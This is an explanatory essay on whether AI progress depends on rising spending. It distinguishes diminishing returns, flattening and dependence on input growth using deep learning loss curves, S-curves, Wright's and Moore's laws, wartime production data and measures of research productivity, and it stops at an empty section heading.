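# Is AI progress held up by rising spending? Diminishing returns and exponentially growing investment

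## Progress per year and progress per unit of effort

A technology can improve at a steady rate year after year even as each extra unit of effort, such as researchers' time, money or computation, achieves less than the one before. This can happen when effort grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by about the same factor every year. Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems, has improved while effort grew in this way. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold a year. Sceptics suspect that nearly all the progress comes from the increased spending and that the method itself has stalled.

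An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that performance rises 10 points each time effort doubles, and that developers double their effort every year.

| Year | Effort (units) | Performance (points) | Gain over the year | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 40 | 10 | 1.25 |

Performance rises in a straight line when plotted against years, but plotting the same five numbers against units of effort gives a curve that flattens and makes progress look nearly over. The first year's 10-point gain took one added unit of effort, the fourth year's took eight, and the fifth year's will take sixteen.

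### Diminishing returns, flattening and dependence on input growth

*Diminishing returns* means that each additional unit of effort produces less improvement than the one before. The invented technology has diminishing returns, as the last column shows.

*Flattening* is the stronger claim that each further doubling of effort adds less performance than earlier doublings did. The invented technology shows no flattening, since every doubling adds 10 points. It would have shown flattening if the four doublings had added 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, bringing performance to 28.

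*Dependence on input growth* is the share of yearly progress that would disappear if effort stopped growing. In the table it is 100%, because performance stays at 40 if effort is frozen at 16 units. But suppose that a doubling of effort adds only 6 points, and that better methods add 4 points a year at any level of effort. Performance still rises by 10 points a year, so yearly gains alone can't distinguish this technology from the one in the table, but freezing effort would now remove only 60% of the progress.

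Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others. Progress per year can slow without any flattening in the returns to effort. If the developers in the table raised effort by only 50% a year, progress would drop to just under 6 points a year, though every doubling would still be worth 10. Progress can also stay steady despite flattening. If successive doublings were worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, developers could still gain 10 points in the second year by multiplying effort by about 2.5. Progress can even depend entirely on growing effort without any diminishing returns. If every unit of effort added 10 points, however many came before it, progress would still stop when effort stopped growing.

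People conflated these claims in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on the blog Econlib, inferred a lull in progress from diminishing returns to data. He reasoned that someone who had absorbed ten good economics books would probably not know even twice as much after a hundred more. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but already well known. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," and developers had measured the decline and planned around it. If the rumours were right, the new development was that models had done worse than the measured decline predicted. Gwern also suggested that the newest models might have received perhaps ten times GPT-4's computation, when earlier generations had made jumps of roughly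 a hundredfold. In the invented example, a tenfold increase brings half the points of a hundredfold one, so a disappointing release could come from a smaller increase in effort with returns unchanged. Sumner granted that the scepticism might have been right for the wrong reason.

### The S-curve

The usual picture of a technology approaching its limit is the S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Murray (2008), in the MIT course *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, puts effort on the horizontal axis, though analysts disagree about whether time or effort belongs there. The limit comes from the technology's physical design. A sailing ship, for instance, has only the power of the wind.

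One of Murray's cases is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in paint thickeners and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, chemists spent about 100 man-years improving its production from naphthalene, and performance rose steadily. From 1958 to 1972 they spent another 70 and gained little, and eventually progress stopped completely. Ordinary diminishing returns would have slowed progress after 1958 even without a limit, because adding 70 man-years to 100 is less than one doubling of total effort. The complete stop is therefore better evidence of a limit than the small gains are. But that limit applied only to production from naphthalene. A pound of orthoxylene, a different raw material, yields 1.4 pounds of phthalic anhydride, compared with 1.2 from a pound of naphthalene.

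Murray warns students that the S-curve "is not a magic forecasting tool", and the invented technology illustrates one reason. Plotted against units of effort, its curve looks like the upper half of an S, but it has no ceiling, because every doubling of effort adds 10 points.

### How deep learning turns computation and data into a model

A deep learning model is a network of simple calculating nodes in layers. The connections between nodes have adjustable strengths, called weights. Developers repeatedly run examples through the network rather than writing out rules for the task. An algorithm measures the error in each output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it.

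A language model trains mostly on text, learning to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training this predictor.

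The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its *loss*, the average prediction error over every token in a test text, where lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero.

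Developers can lower the loss by enlarging the network or training it on more text. Either step increases the *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Training compute is the most common measure of effort in studies of deep learning, partly because researchers can estimate it from the sizes of the model and its training data.

Loss does not measure the progress developers make after pre-training, when they refine a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on this later stage. The unmeasured progress can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference that Lorica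 (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning.

### Logarithmic returns and power laws

The invented technology has *logarithmic returns*, meaning that multiplying effort by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Its performance is 10 × log₂(effort), so each doubling of effort adds 10 points and each tenfold increase adds 33.2.

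| Effort (units) | Performance (points) | Gain from the tenfold increase | Gain per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 10 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 66.4 | 33.2 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 0.037 |

On ordinary axes, these numbers form a curve that starts steep and keeps getting flatter. A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by their ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart. Logarithmic returns form a straight line when effort is on a logarithmic axis and performance is on an ordinary one.

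OpenAI published charts of this kind in 2024 for its model o1, plotting accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) objects that the straight lines conceal very serious diminishing returns, because equal steps in accuracy required exponentially more compute. This is correct, but a straight line on those axes also means that each doubling of compute raised accuracy by as much as the last, so the trend did not flatten over the range in the charts.

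Under a *power law*, multiplying effort by a given factor always changes the result by the same percentage. Loss in deep learning roughly follows a power law. Suppose loss starts at 4 and falls 10% with each doubling of training compute, so loss is 4 × compute^(−0.152). These numbers are made up, and actual loss falls by less per doubling.

| Training compute (units) | Loss | Fall from the doubling | Fall in per cent | Fall per added unit |
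|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 8 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 16 | 2.62 | 0.29 | 10% | 0.04 |

On ordinary axes, this loss falls sharply and then seems almost flat. The curve straightens partly if only the compute axis is logarithmic, and becomes a straight line if both axes are.

The table also shows that "flattening" depends on the measure, because each doubling reduces loss by fewer points than the previous one but by the same percentage. A claim of flattening is therefore clear only if the measure is specified, and the natural baseline for a quantity that has long followed a power law is that power law. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-sentence note on Gwern's website, uses this baseline when it defines diminishing returns as returns worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

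Scores with a maximum cause a further problem. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plots accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam for language models, against total compute. At the high end of its fitted curve, a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by only about 1 to 2 percentage points, less than earlier tenfold increases did, so the curve is flattening in the strict sense. But it levels off near 95%, and scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gain per tenfold increase had to shrink eventually, whatever was happening to the models' underlying ability.

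Progress can accelerate even when returns to effort diminish. If performance started at 10 with one unit of effort and grew with the square root of effort, doubling effort every year would raise performance to about 14, 20, 28 and 40. The yearly gain would rise from about 4 points to 12, while the gain per added unit of effort would fall from about 4.1 points to 1.5.

### The question about deep learning

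The view that deep learning has already flattened and now advances only through rising spending combines two claims, and the evidence in the news mostly concerns neither. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study as reporting that scaling is hitting limits. Later the same month, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

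That rate is hard to reconcile with a technology that has stopped improving, but it measures progress per year, not per unit of effort. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up by applying two years of research and a reserve of unused computing capacity at about the same time. If so, effort jumped, and the return on each doubling of effort may not have changed. Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pre-training has not plateaued, but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

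If deep learning has flattened and also depends wholly on input growth, extrapolating the yearly trend will overshoot. Progress would fade even while spending kept doubling, and would stop if spending levelled off. If returns have merely diminished, the trend can last as long as effort keeps multiplying, and forecasting AI largely means forecasting budgets and chips. In the first table, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two would cut progress to 5 points a year but not end it. The slowdown would be smaller still if progress depended little on input growth, because better methods would keep adding to it.

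Budgets cannot keep multiplying forever. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the computation for a frontier training run cost about $500 million and that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that hardware, algorithms and systems must keep becoming more efficient for the rising computation to stay affordable.

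Small gains in a technical score may still be worth a lot of money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential", and saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) finds that claim about value poorly defined. In its own model, however, exponentially growing training budgets can be profitable, provided that efficiency in hardware, data or model size also grows exponentially and training data does not run short. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) conclude in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company scaling exponentially faster than its rivals will eventually have little advantage in capability.

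All of these forecasts assume that people supply the research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could speed up the search for the next enough to overcome diminishing returns. A finding that past progress depended on rising human effort and spending would not rule that out.

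## Choosing what to plot progress against

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He put effort rather than time on the horizontal axis because technologies improve through people's work, not the passage of time. Extending a chart of performance against years therefore assumes that the amount of work will keep growing or shrinking as it has in the past. That assumption fails if a company doubles the research budget or closes the laboratory, even though the technology's potential hasn't changed. A chart of performance against effort shows how much improvement each amount of work brings, and the budget determines only how quickly developers move along the curve.

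*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Foster explained the shape of the curve by what researchers do at each stage. Early on, they mostly experiment and fail, so their effort brings little measurable improvement. They then exploit what they have learned, and performance climbs quickly until it nears a physical or architectural limit. Foster also used the rate of improvement per unit of effort in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to predict correctly that competitive advantage would shift from memory makers to software makers.

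But effort is harder to measure than time. Murray gives the example of pharmaceutical research, where spending rose steeply while approvals of new drugs fell after the late 1990s. Most comparisons used nominal dollars, but biomedical research was also getting more expensive, so real effort grew considerably less than nominal spending did. The starting point also matters, because regulators had cleared a backlog of applications in the 1990s, and the later fall in approvals may have been a return to the earlier trend.

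### Rising returns behind a steady trend

Clayton Christensen, the business scholar later known for the theory of disruptive innovation, plotted progress against both years and engineering effort in a 1992 study of computer disk drives. He measured progress by areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. Murray reports that density rose by an average of 34% a year across all the models that manufacturers introduced between 1970 and 1989. The pace was very steady, and the chart against years shows no S-curve. When Christensen replaced years with engineering effort, using the industry's revenue as a stand-in, the line bent upwards because each further unit of effort had increased density by more than the one before.

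Returns can therefore rise or fall while the yearly trend stays steady. But the upward bend depends on measuring density in absolute terms. At 34% a year, density multiplies about 260-fold in 19 years, so if effort grew steadily but more slowly, each later unit of effort would add more density. Measuring percentage gains instead could reverse the conclusion, because if revenue grew over the period, each later 34% gain took more of it. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of engineering effort, since firms can change the share they spend on engineers.

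Christensen also found that a component's performance can plateau because managers expect it to. When they think the component will soon reach its limit, they move their engineers to its successor. Work on the old component then stops, so its performance levels off whether or not it had reached a limit.

A good reason to use Foster's axis, cumulative effort, is that it distinguishes an abandoned technology from an exhausted one. The two look the same on a chart against years. When progress is plotted against effort, the abandoned technology's line ends, while the exhausted one's continues to the right without rising. Chemists kept working on the naphthalene process long after its progress had slowed, so a loss of interest can't explain that plateau.

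Firms in the same industry can differ greatly in when they switch to new technologies. Murray contrasts IBM, which relied heavily on new component technologies, with Hewlett-Packard, which kept improving existing ones. IBM made three incremental improvements for every four radical ones, while Hewlett-Packard made four incremental improvements for every radical one.

Gans and colleagues build a general theory on such choices. They argue that a technology has a range of possible S-curves, and that a firm's decisions select one of them. Their main example is the electric car, where Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place used existing batteries largely unchanged and built stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors put in more than $1 billion.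 Tesla started with an expensive sports car and spent longer improving the technology, and battery costs fell 90% between 2010 and 2018.

They also cite a laboratory experiment by Manso and Ederer, in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Of those paid for profits throughout the experiment, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those paid only for profits in the second half, who could experiment in the first half without losing pay. The first group's profits would have levelled off below what the business could yield.

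From this, Gans and colleagues suggest that strategy, rather than physics, limits long-term performance. That goes too far for naphthalene, but a plateau alone is still weak evidence of a physical limit. A widespread belief that deep learning had stalled could slow it in the same way, by cutting the budgets that further progress depends on.

### Why steady growth makes time and effort hard to separate

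Effort usually grows over time rather than rising and falling, so it is hard to tell from history whether performance depends on effort or on the passage of time. This problem is clearest for production costs, where researchers have long compared two laws.

*Wright's law* is named after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture in 1936. It holds that the cost of a unit falls as a power law of cumulative production, the number of units ever made. Cumulative production serves as a proxy for accumulated effort. A rival law, generalised from Moore's law for computer chips, holds that cost falls exponentially with time.

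Devendra Sahal pointed out that the first law turns into the second whenever production grows exponentially. Let x be cumulative production, t the time in years, and A, B, g and w positive constants. Wright's law is

cost = B × x^(−w).

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, then

x = A × e^(gt).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt).

B and A^(−w) are constants, so cost falls exponentially at the rate wg, as the generalised Moore's law predicts. The formula also works for annual production, because when annual production grows exponentially, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate.

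Three hypothetical products show the difficulty. The first becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which happens every two years. The second becomes 36% cheaper with each doubling, but doublings take four years. The third becomes about 10.6% cheaper every year, however many units its makers produce. All three have the same price history, and only a change in the growth rate of production would reveal the difference.

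Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. For successive dates in the past, they fitted each law to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was nearly as accurate. Differences in accuracy between the laws were about a tenth as large as those between technologies.

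Sahal's identity explains the near tie. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponent w that Nagy and colleagues measured for each technology was close to its rate of cost decline divided by its rate of production growth. They also tried a law that combined time with cumulative production, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the main comparison. When two explanatory variables rise together, a statistical fit can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and a slightly different sample gives a different split.

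The same problem arises with other measures of effort. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016) extends Sahal's identity to patents and revenue. Across 28 fields of technology, performance closely followed an exponential trend over time but correlated only weakly with the number of patents. The study concludes that, at least when designs change, Moore's law is more fundamental and Wright's law follows from it. But patents are a crude measure of research effort, so they would correlate weakly with performance even if effort caused all of the progress.

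### Wartime production as a test

Separating the effect of time from that of effort requires a case in which effort changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then levelled off and fell as the war required. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

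That indifference to cost matters because falling prices normally raise demand, and therefore production. A model by the economist William Nordhaus, which Lafond and colleagues use, shows how this can distort estimates of how much experience lowers costs. Suppose that costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, that demand would grow 10% a year at constant prices, and that each 1% cut in price adds another 1% to demand. Production then grows by about 15% a year. Comparing costs with production gives an exponent of 5/15, or one third, so each doubling of cumulative production seems to cut costs by about 21%. That is close to Wright's original figure of about 20%, even though experience has no effect on costs in this example.

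Lafond and colleagues assembled three wartime datasets and divided the fall in costs between experience and a time trend. They measured experience by cumulative production of the item. The time trend was improvement that came at the same monthly pace however much a factory had built.

| Data | Coverage | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 monthly series, mostly for aircraft | 33% |
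| Cost per unit | 523 military products, each at two dates | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 price indices for branches of the War Department | 54% |

Experience therefore reduced costs, but it accounted for only about half of the decline. The study's journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also finds the two causes roughly equally important.

The labour figures are the most reliable of the three. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each category its own time trend, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. They also had to estimate how much manufacturers had built before the war. For aircraft, they assumed about 60,000 planes, compared with 300,000 built during the war. Other plausible assumptions raised the time trend's share, but not above about 70%.

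This only partly undermines Foster's argument, because the time trend may reflect unmeasured effort. It can include knowledge from other industries, and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research and development on each product. Improvements that seem to a factory owner to come with time may be the result of someone else's work. Foster's axis requires a measure of all the relevant effort, but the measures analysts have usually cover only part of it.

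### Logarithmic returns in science

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher applied the same kind of reasoning to science as a whole. In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, he proposed a law of logarithmic returns, under which the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort. He later named it Gibbon's law in *Epistemetrics*, after the historian Edward Gibbon.

Rescher inferred the law from two historical trends. Scientific effort, in both people and money, had grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries had arrived at a roughly constant rate. If discoveries number F = kt after t years, and total effort is E = E₀ × e^(gt), eliminating t gives

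F = (k/g) × ln(E/E₀).

This is Sahal's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. Anything that accumulates at a steady rate while effort grows exponentially, even the number of years elapsed, will be logarithmic in effort. The law is a correct summary of the two trends, but it would be circular to infer it from steady progress under growing effort and then cite it to explain why steady progress needs growing effort. The history would look the same if discoveries came at a constant rate for some other reason.

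Judging which discoveries are "first-rate" adds another risk. If historians tend to pick a similar number of great discoveries from every decade, the constant rate comes partly from how they choose.

The shape of the law also depends on how progress is counted. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) takes as its null hypothesis that growth rates stay constant when inputs increase exponentially. With inputs growing this way, a constant percentage growth rate implies a power law in effort, whereas Rescher's constant number of discoveries a year implies a logarithm. We can't tell which is right, or whether either is, just from knowing that inputs have grown faster than results.

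*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested Rescher's law against publication records from 19th-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of researchers with the number of first-rate contributors. The records broadly supported the law, except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold increase in effort raises results tenfold, so returns diminish much less severely than under Rescher's law. The relation between growth in researchers and growth in results also fluctuated strongly. When Wagner-Döbler instead counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, returns were constant or even increasing. Rescher's law may therefore apply to major advances in established fields but not to scientific output in general.

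Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later argued for logarithmic returns without relying on the historical trends. He started from uncertainty about how hard problems are. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from one hour to a million hours to solve, and the time needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges in between. Raising the total work from 10 hours to 100 then adds a one-in-six chance of success, and so does raising it from 10,000 to 100,000. With 600 such problems, each tenfold increase in the hours spent on every problem would solve about 100 more.

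This argument avoids the circularity because it derives the logarithm from the spread of difficulties, but it depends on an assumption about that spread. If most of the problems were about equally hard, researchers would solve few of them for a long time and then many in quick succession. The argument also leaves out discoveries that make other problems easier. In the example, returns stop after a million hours per problem because no unsolved problems remain, so logarithmic returns over a long period don't guarantee that the next tenfold increase will be worth as much.

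### Cumulative and current effort

Rescher's law and Wright's law are both stated in terms of *cumulative effort*, the total of all the work so far. In other cases only *current effort* matters, such as the number of units a factory makes this year or the size of one training run. The distinction makes almost no difference while effort grows exponentially, but it makes a large difference when growth stops.

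Take the invented technology again, with effort doubling every year and each doubling adding 10 points. If effort has been doubling for a long time, the total to date is always about twice the current year's effort, so the two versions of the technology improve at the same rate. Suppose developers hold effort at 16 units a year from year 4 onwards.

| Year | Effort that year | Total effort to date | Performance if current effort counts | Performance if cumulative effort counts |
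|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 16 | 48 | 40 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 64 | 40 | 50 |
| 7 | 16 | 80 | 40 | 53.2 |
| 8 | 16 | 96 | 40 | 55.8 |

If only current effort counts, progress stops as soon as effort stops growing. If cumulative effort counts, progress is 42% below its usual yearly rate in the first year of flat effort and 58% below it in the second. The first 10 points after the freeze take two years, the next 10 take four, and the 10 after that take eight. Progress never quite stops, but it soon becomes very slow, a pattern Rescher calls logarithmic retardation.

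The evidence from manufacturing mostly favours cumulative effort. Nagy and colleagues tested Goddard's law, in which cost depends only on annual production, as it would if economies of scale drove costs down. Over short periods, it forecast worse than the other laws by a small but statistically significant margin. Annual production rarely fell in their data, so this was a weak test.

Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but Lafond and colleagues show that the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across their data, monthly output had a negligible effect once they accounted for time and experience. Mishina had earlier found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production shrank, but this result did not generalise to Lafond and colleagues'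 larger sample.

Some technologies fall between the two cases because past effort can lose its value as workers leave or designs change. If a fifth of accumulated experience disappears each year, constant effort can never build up more than five years' worth. Progress then stops, but later than it would if nothing carried over.

Deep learning depends on both current and cumulative effort. Training compute is mostly current effort, because a model's loss depends on its own training run. The compute used for last year's model does not reduce this year's loss unless developers reuse the old model, for instance by training it further or having it write training data. Repeating a run of the same size with the same methods gives roughly the same loss. Research into better methods is closer to cumulative effort, since a useful algorithm from last year still works today. If a developer froze its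 computing budget and research staff, and chips stopped getting cheaper, gains from larger training runs would end at once, while gains from better methods would shrink more gradually.

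## Measuring how productive research is

How fast those gains would shrink depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this across the American economy, in fields from computer chips to farming. Many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues found that almost everywhere they looked, sustaining that rate takes more and more researchers.

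Their measure is *research productivity*, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of effective researchers.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so they use the technology's growth rate to measure the flow of new ideas. If a technology keeps improving 2% a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

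Companies usually report how much they spend on research, not how many people work on a particular problem. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in an earlier working paper with the same title, therefore divide research spending by the average income of male university graduates. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If spending and incomes both double, it still has 200, so rising costs don't inflate measured effort the way they did in pharmaceutical research. Measuring effort by spending also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

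### Moore's law

The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of about 35% a year with continuous compounding (ln 2 ÷ 2). Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the number of effective researchers working on chips rose 18-fold.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
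|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of chip density | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity (growth rate ÷ researchers) | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced growth of 630% a year.

The researcher count is the weakest part of the calculation. Bloom and colleagues added up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers. Many of these firms also did unrelated research, so the result depends on how much of their spending is counted. The narrowest count of the whole industry gives an 8-fold fall in research productivity, and the broadest gives a 26-fold fall. Missing data from early firms, many of which no longer exist, would exaggerate the decline. Ideas borrowed from other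 fields would make the decline look smaller, because they raise growth without adding to the industry's spending.

The blog Nintil points out that the fall is far larger for Intel alone, at 347-fold, and asks whether some companies got worse at research. The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel's rise. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and its spending then grew enormously, while the numerator was still the whole industry's growth rate. The narrow industry-wide count is a better test, and research productivity still fell by seven-eighths on that measure.

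### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Some economists had argued that research productivity might be constant for each product even if it was falling for the economy as a whole. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues tested this idea by studying individual products. Where the table gives two figures, they measured research effort in two ways.

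| Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Survival, all cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% |
| Survival, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% |
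| Survival, heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% |

For the diseases, the first figure measures research effort by scientific publications and the second by clinical trials. Research productivity for cancer as a whole was almost constant going by publications, but halved every 12 years going by clinical trials. In two of the cancer series, it rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

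Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies, using a firm's sales growth to measure its output of ideas. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Productivity rose at only 12% of the firms. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but productivity still fell at least sixfold when those decades were included. Sales are a rough measure of ideas, though, and a firm's growth may slow simply because it has already won most of its market.

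For the whole economy, progress is measured by growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, about 5.1% a year. The growth rate therefore fell only by a factor of about 1.8 (41/23), and most of the measured fall in research productivity comes from the rising number of researchers.

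The writer Alexey Guzey rejects total factor productivity as a measure of innovation because it is a residual, so it can fall when regulation gets worse or capital goes to badly run firms, even if scientists are discovering as much as ever. The measure of research is also crude, since the national accounts include spending on music, books and films. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 41. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, true innovation would have had to speed up 23-fold while measured growth slowed, which is hard to believe. The objection doesn't affect the results for chips and crops, which are based on physical quantities (transistors and bushels).

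### The idea production function

Economists describe how research turns into progress with an *idea production function*. A common form is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × S^λ.

A is the level of the technology, such as the density of a chip, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. S is current research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent β determines how much harder further percentage gains become as the technology advances. The exponent λ determines how much more progress a larger group of researchers makes at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 68%.

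Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × A^(−β) × S^λ.

If β is zero, constant effort produces constant growth. If β is positive, A^(−β) shrinks as the technology improves, so effort has to rise to keep the growth rate up. Write g_A for the growth rate of the technology and g_S for that of research effort. Then A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of β × g_A, while S^λ grows at a rate of λ × g_S. Growth is steady when the two cancel out, which gives

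g_A = (λ/β) × g_S.

Long-run growth in the technology is therefore proportional to growth in research effort. The amount of effort affects how advanced the technology is, but not its long-run growth rate. A country that permanently doubles its number of researchers grows faster at first, but this effect on growth fades.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated β from the trends. For chips, research productivity fell about 7% a year while density grew 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5% a year while total factor productivity grew about 1.5%, so β is more than 3. By this measure, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any technology in the study with a positive β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's.

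This is because research on chips expanded so quickly. Once a technology is growing steadily, research productivity equals a constant divided by research effort, S, so it falls exactly as fast as effort grows, whatever the value of β. Two hypothetical fields with the same idea production function (β = 0.2, λ = 1) illustrate this.

| | Slowly expanding field | Rapidly expanding field |
|---|---|---|
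| Yearly growth of research effort | 2% | 7% |
| Yearly growth of the technology | 10% | 35% |
| Research productivity after 30 years (start = 100) | 55 | 12 |

The rapidly expanding field is improving three and a half times as fast as the other, and percentage gains get harder at the same rate in both as the technology advances. Yet it seems to be running out of ideas if you look only at the last row. A fall in research productivity therefore doesn't prove that a field is near exhaustion. Stronger evidence would be a falling growth rate while research effort kept growing at its old pace.

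The function also shows that research productivity can fall without progress flattening. When λ is 1, each unit of effort adds the same amount to A^β, so A eventually follows a power law in cumulative effort with an exponent of 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies chip density by 2⁵, or 32. If β is 3, roughly its value for the whole economy, each doubling multiplies productivity by only 1.26. In both cases, each doubling brings the same percentage gain as the one before.

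Whether growth depends on rising inputs is a separate question. For any positive β, the growth rate would eventually approach zero if effort stopped growing, though this could take a long time. The function implies that if chipmakers had held their research effort constant, the growth rate of density would have halved after about 15 years.

### Percentage gains or absolute gains

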